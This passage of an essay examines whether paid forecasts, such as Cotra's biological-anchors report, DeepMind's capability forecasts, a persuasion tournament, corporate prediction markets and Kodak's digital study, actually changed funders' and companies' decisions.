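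The threshold also protected the decision from a large error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges the headline date to be about 20 years too late, mostly because of one input. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was closer to 200%. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that effective computing power would grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one.

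A funder that used the median date to schedule its spending would have made a serious mistake, but one that only needed to know whether the chance of early AI was above 10% would not have, because that chance is above 10% in both versions of the model.

People who were there disagree about which kind of funder Open Philanthropy was. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that long timelines had effectively controlled its funding. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like Cotra's. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI earlier than the date in Cotra's report. Ord added that he and seven others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote down their timelines in 2017, and the middle of their median dates was 2034. The date from that quick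 poll is closer to most current forecasts than the report's date, though the milestones differ. Matthew Barnett still defends a date of around 2045 for the tenfold acceleration in economic growth that Cotra was forecasting.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at an early arrival of AI, because staff thought they could do more good in that case. Another commenter, who appears to be Karnofsky, recalled spending a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organisation should do if it had ten years, five or three. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed enough to justify urgent action, and that he wanted to put as little effort into a prediction as he could while still making good decisions.

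Karnofsky also thought acting on more accurate timelines could have led to worse grants, because many of the people with the shortest timelines had wanted him to spend faster on alignment research and put less into policy. By December 2025, his probability for a date around 2031 had risen above 50%. He is defending his record, but the published statements from 2016 support his account of the threshold. They don't show how individual grants would have differed under another forecast, which is what Yudkowsky asked for.

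Demand for this research depended heavily on Karnofsky. Cotra told Wiblin that he had driven much of the work on timelines, and that the leadership's interest "evaporated a little bit" after he left. She thought that under other leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do the research.

### From a tournament to a funding programme

AI companies have bought forecasts too. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested early Gemini models for skills such as hacking, persuasion and copying themselves to other machines. They found no strong dangerous capabilities, so they commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate when later models might pass the tests. The forecasters' median dates fell in the second half of the 2020s.

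A company could use a forecast like this to estimate how long it has to build safeguards. But when Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework two months later, it planned to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training progress, neither of which depends on a forecast date. The forecasts may have influenced staffing or the choice of tests, but the company has not publicly connected them to any decision.

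The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 has a clearer connection to a funder's decision. Its forecasters badly underestimated AI progress, but they expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their debates also showed that progress on those benchmarks would not settle their disagreement about AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Open Philanthropy staff told it this had helped prompt a request for proposals on better benchmarks.

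Coefficient Giving dates that request to November 2023, about a year after the tournament ended. In it, the funder cites the tournament as an example of how debate "doesn't tend to lead to much agreement" when people interpret limited evidence differently. The funder therefore used the forecasters' disagreement as well as their forecasts that existing benchmarks would soon saturate.

Cotra ran the programme to get early warning of whether AI agents would become effective, and she asked applicants for tasks much harder and more realistic than those in existing benchmarks. She told Wiblin that it led to $25 million in grants, plus $2 million to $3 million for other evidence about AI's impact. She accepted that a sceptic could say she should have spread her effort over ten areas and funded twice as much.

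The grants may also have advanced AI capabilities as a side effect. A critic objected that at least two went to professors who were building AI agents. One was a $1 million grant to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark, which developers can use to improve their agents and others can use to measure them.

Open Philanthropy paid little for the tournament. It had not funded the event specifically, but it later gave the organisers a $75,000 prize for the best recent challenge to its views. If the tournament made the $25 million of grants even 1% more useful, it was worth $250,000. In December 2022, before the request, Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. That spending needs a much larger benefit to justify it.

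### Whether $100 million bought better decisions

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on it, and said the movement could not point to clearly better decisions as a result.

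Abramovitch accepted that funders should sometimes back risky projects, most of which will fail. But that strategy requires them to stop funding projects that haven't worked, and he thought forecasting had kept its funding because it was a popular hobby in the movement. He compared it with malaria charities, which can point to about 200,000 lives saved. He also argued that if forecasts were useful enough, buyers would be paying teams to answer important questions. Most of the money had instead gone to platforms and tools.

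Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the institute's effect is confidential. He said it had informed AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. It had shown the details mainly to its funders. His best public example of a changed decision was the benchmark request. He also listed citations in major reports and newspapers. He thought the institute should be compared with think tanks and data projects, whose effects are also hard to trace.

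Rosenberg conceded that forecasting's impact was "far from the dream" he had long had for it. Forecasts of AI capabilities had underwhelmed him, and he said the institute had not yet identified which forecasters people should trust. It also still struggled to fit its conditional forecasts to the choices policymakers face.

The public evidence can't justify the full $100 million. If the tournament had made the benchmark grants 20% more useful, the gain would be worth $5 million, and 20 such gains would be needed to cover the total. One would cover most of the $6.3 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the institute. So whether the spending was worthwhile may depend on whether we consider one research group or all the platforms, tournaments and software that Abramovitch counted.

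Confidential evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh, because a failed project can be as secret as a successful one. The funders who saw the case studies can judge it better, but they had chosen to make the grants. Abramovitch also pointed out that Rosenberg's job gives him a reason to think forecasting is useful. Rosenberg had disclosed this, and it doesn't make his examples false.

One critic noted that superforecasters in the tournament gave only about a 1% chance of human extinction from AI, and feared that advice based on such views had weakened companies' safety policies. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts had been fairly close. That agreement offers limited reassurance, given both groups' record in forecasting AI.

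The two sides partly disagree about what counts as forecasting. Rosenberg cited *AI 2027* and career advice based on timelines as evidence that forecasts influence people. In an earlier debate, another commenter guessed that research on AI timelines had shifted more philanthropic money in recent years than any other research. If that is right, forecasts have had a large effect, but the best-known examples came from small teams that wrote out their reasoning at length. That supports paying for research like Cotra's more than paying for another platform.

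### Accurate forecasts that managers did not use

A former adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs the Swift Centre, thinks forecasters often answer questions that nobody in government has asked. They spend weeks on exact wording while officials are still trying to work out which risks to watch. When an adviser puts a percentage in a paper for a minister, a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. The former Treasury adviser had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly.

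The adviser finds numbers more useful for exposing disagreement. Two officials may both call an event "likely" and then discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart. Comparing probabilities could also help the lab choosing between the fast and slow agendas. If one leader puts the chance of an early milestone at 30% and another at 70%, they fall on opposite sides of the 44.4% switching point and should want different agendas. They can learn this in a meeting before paying anyone for a forecast.

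Companies have tried to avoid irrelevant questions by letting employees bet on the firm's own plans. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and a large materials company they called Firm X. Employees traded on questions such as how many vehicles Ford would sell. The markets had few traders and small rewards, and Google's employees were too optimistic about their company. Even so, the markets' forecasts beat those of the companies' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower.

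That improvement reduces the size of a typical error by only about 13%. An expert who usually misses by 1,000 vehicles would miss by about 870 using the market. This is worth something only if a manager would order different parts or schedule different shifts as a result. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that businesses have been slow to use prediction markets in their decisions, despite economists' enthusiasm.

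The founder of two companies that sell forecasting software, Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, has worked with more than 150 organisations since 2006 and reports that none cancelled because the predictions were inaccurate. Those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results. The founder also says that managers ignored accurate warnings about late products, overspent budgets and weak demand when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. A seller has an obvious reason to blame the customer, but this account fits the evidence from Google and Ford that accuracy was not the main obstacle.

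Kodak is the best-known case of a company that supposedly ignored a good forecast. In 1981, after Sony announced an electronic camera, Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vince Barabba, studied whether digital photography could replace film, and how soon. He looked at equipment costs, image quality and how well cameras, screens and printers would work together. He concluded that it could, but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare.

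In *How Kodak Failed*, Chunka Mui (2012) argues that the company wasted those years. Kodak mostly used digital technology to support film, and in the 1990s spent more than $500 million on Advantix, a system that let photographers preview their pictures but still recorded them on film. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, disputes this account. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016), he writes that managers understood the threat and invested heavily in digital products. Kodak led US digital camera sales for a time in the 2000s. But film was difficult to make, which kept competitors out and profits high. Any electronics company could buy the parts for a digital camera, so success in digital photography could not replace the profits from film.

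If Mui is right, Kodak failed to act on a valuable forecast, but if Shih is right, the forecast was worth much less than it seems because no available strategy would have saved the old business. Kodak could still have used the warning to close film factories in better order or move its chemists into other industries. Managers could not work out from the date alone which of these to do, and a ten-year estimate did not give them a specific year in which they had to choose.

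### What the used forecasts had in common

A forecast is easier to use when the buyer has named the decision it will inform, who will make that decision and by when, and the threshold at which they will choose differently.

| Forecast | Decision named beforehand | Owner | Deadline for the decision | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund prize | Overall approach to AI | Nick Beckstead | None | 10% and 45% for AGI by 2043 | Fund collapsed |
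| Open Philanthropy contest | None | Anonymous panel | None | None | Views changed little |
| Biological anchors | How strongly to favour AI work | Holden Karnofsky | None | Roughly 10% within 20 years | Supported the existing bet |
| Persuasion tournament | None | Ajeya Cotra, afterwards | None | None | Helped prompt $25 million in grants |
| Kodak's study | None in particular | Senior management | About ten years | None | Disputed |

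None of these buyers had all four, so the cases can't prove that the full set works. The evidence is strongest for having an owner. Cotra had a budget and could turn a finding about benchmarks into a funding programme, although nobody had planned the tournament for that purpose. Karnofsky wanted the timelines research and knew how he would use it, and interest faded when he left.

There is also reasonable evidence for agreeing on a threshold. A threshold let Open Philanthropy use a report whose central date was probably decades wrong. The 2023 contest had no threshold, so nobody can tell whether a small change in the judges' views was disappointing or confirmed that the existing grants were sound.

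The case for a deadline is mostly common sense. Without one, Kodak's managers could always wait another year, as could a lab whose leaders find a forecast unwelcome. The founder of Inkling Markets wants funders to study the few organisations that use forecasts, and to test agreements in which leaders commit in advance to how a forecast will change a decision. But a leader who signs such an agreement gives up some control, which many of the founder's customers had refused to do.
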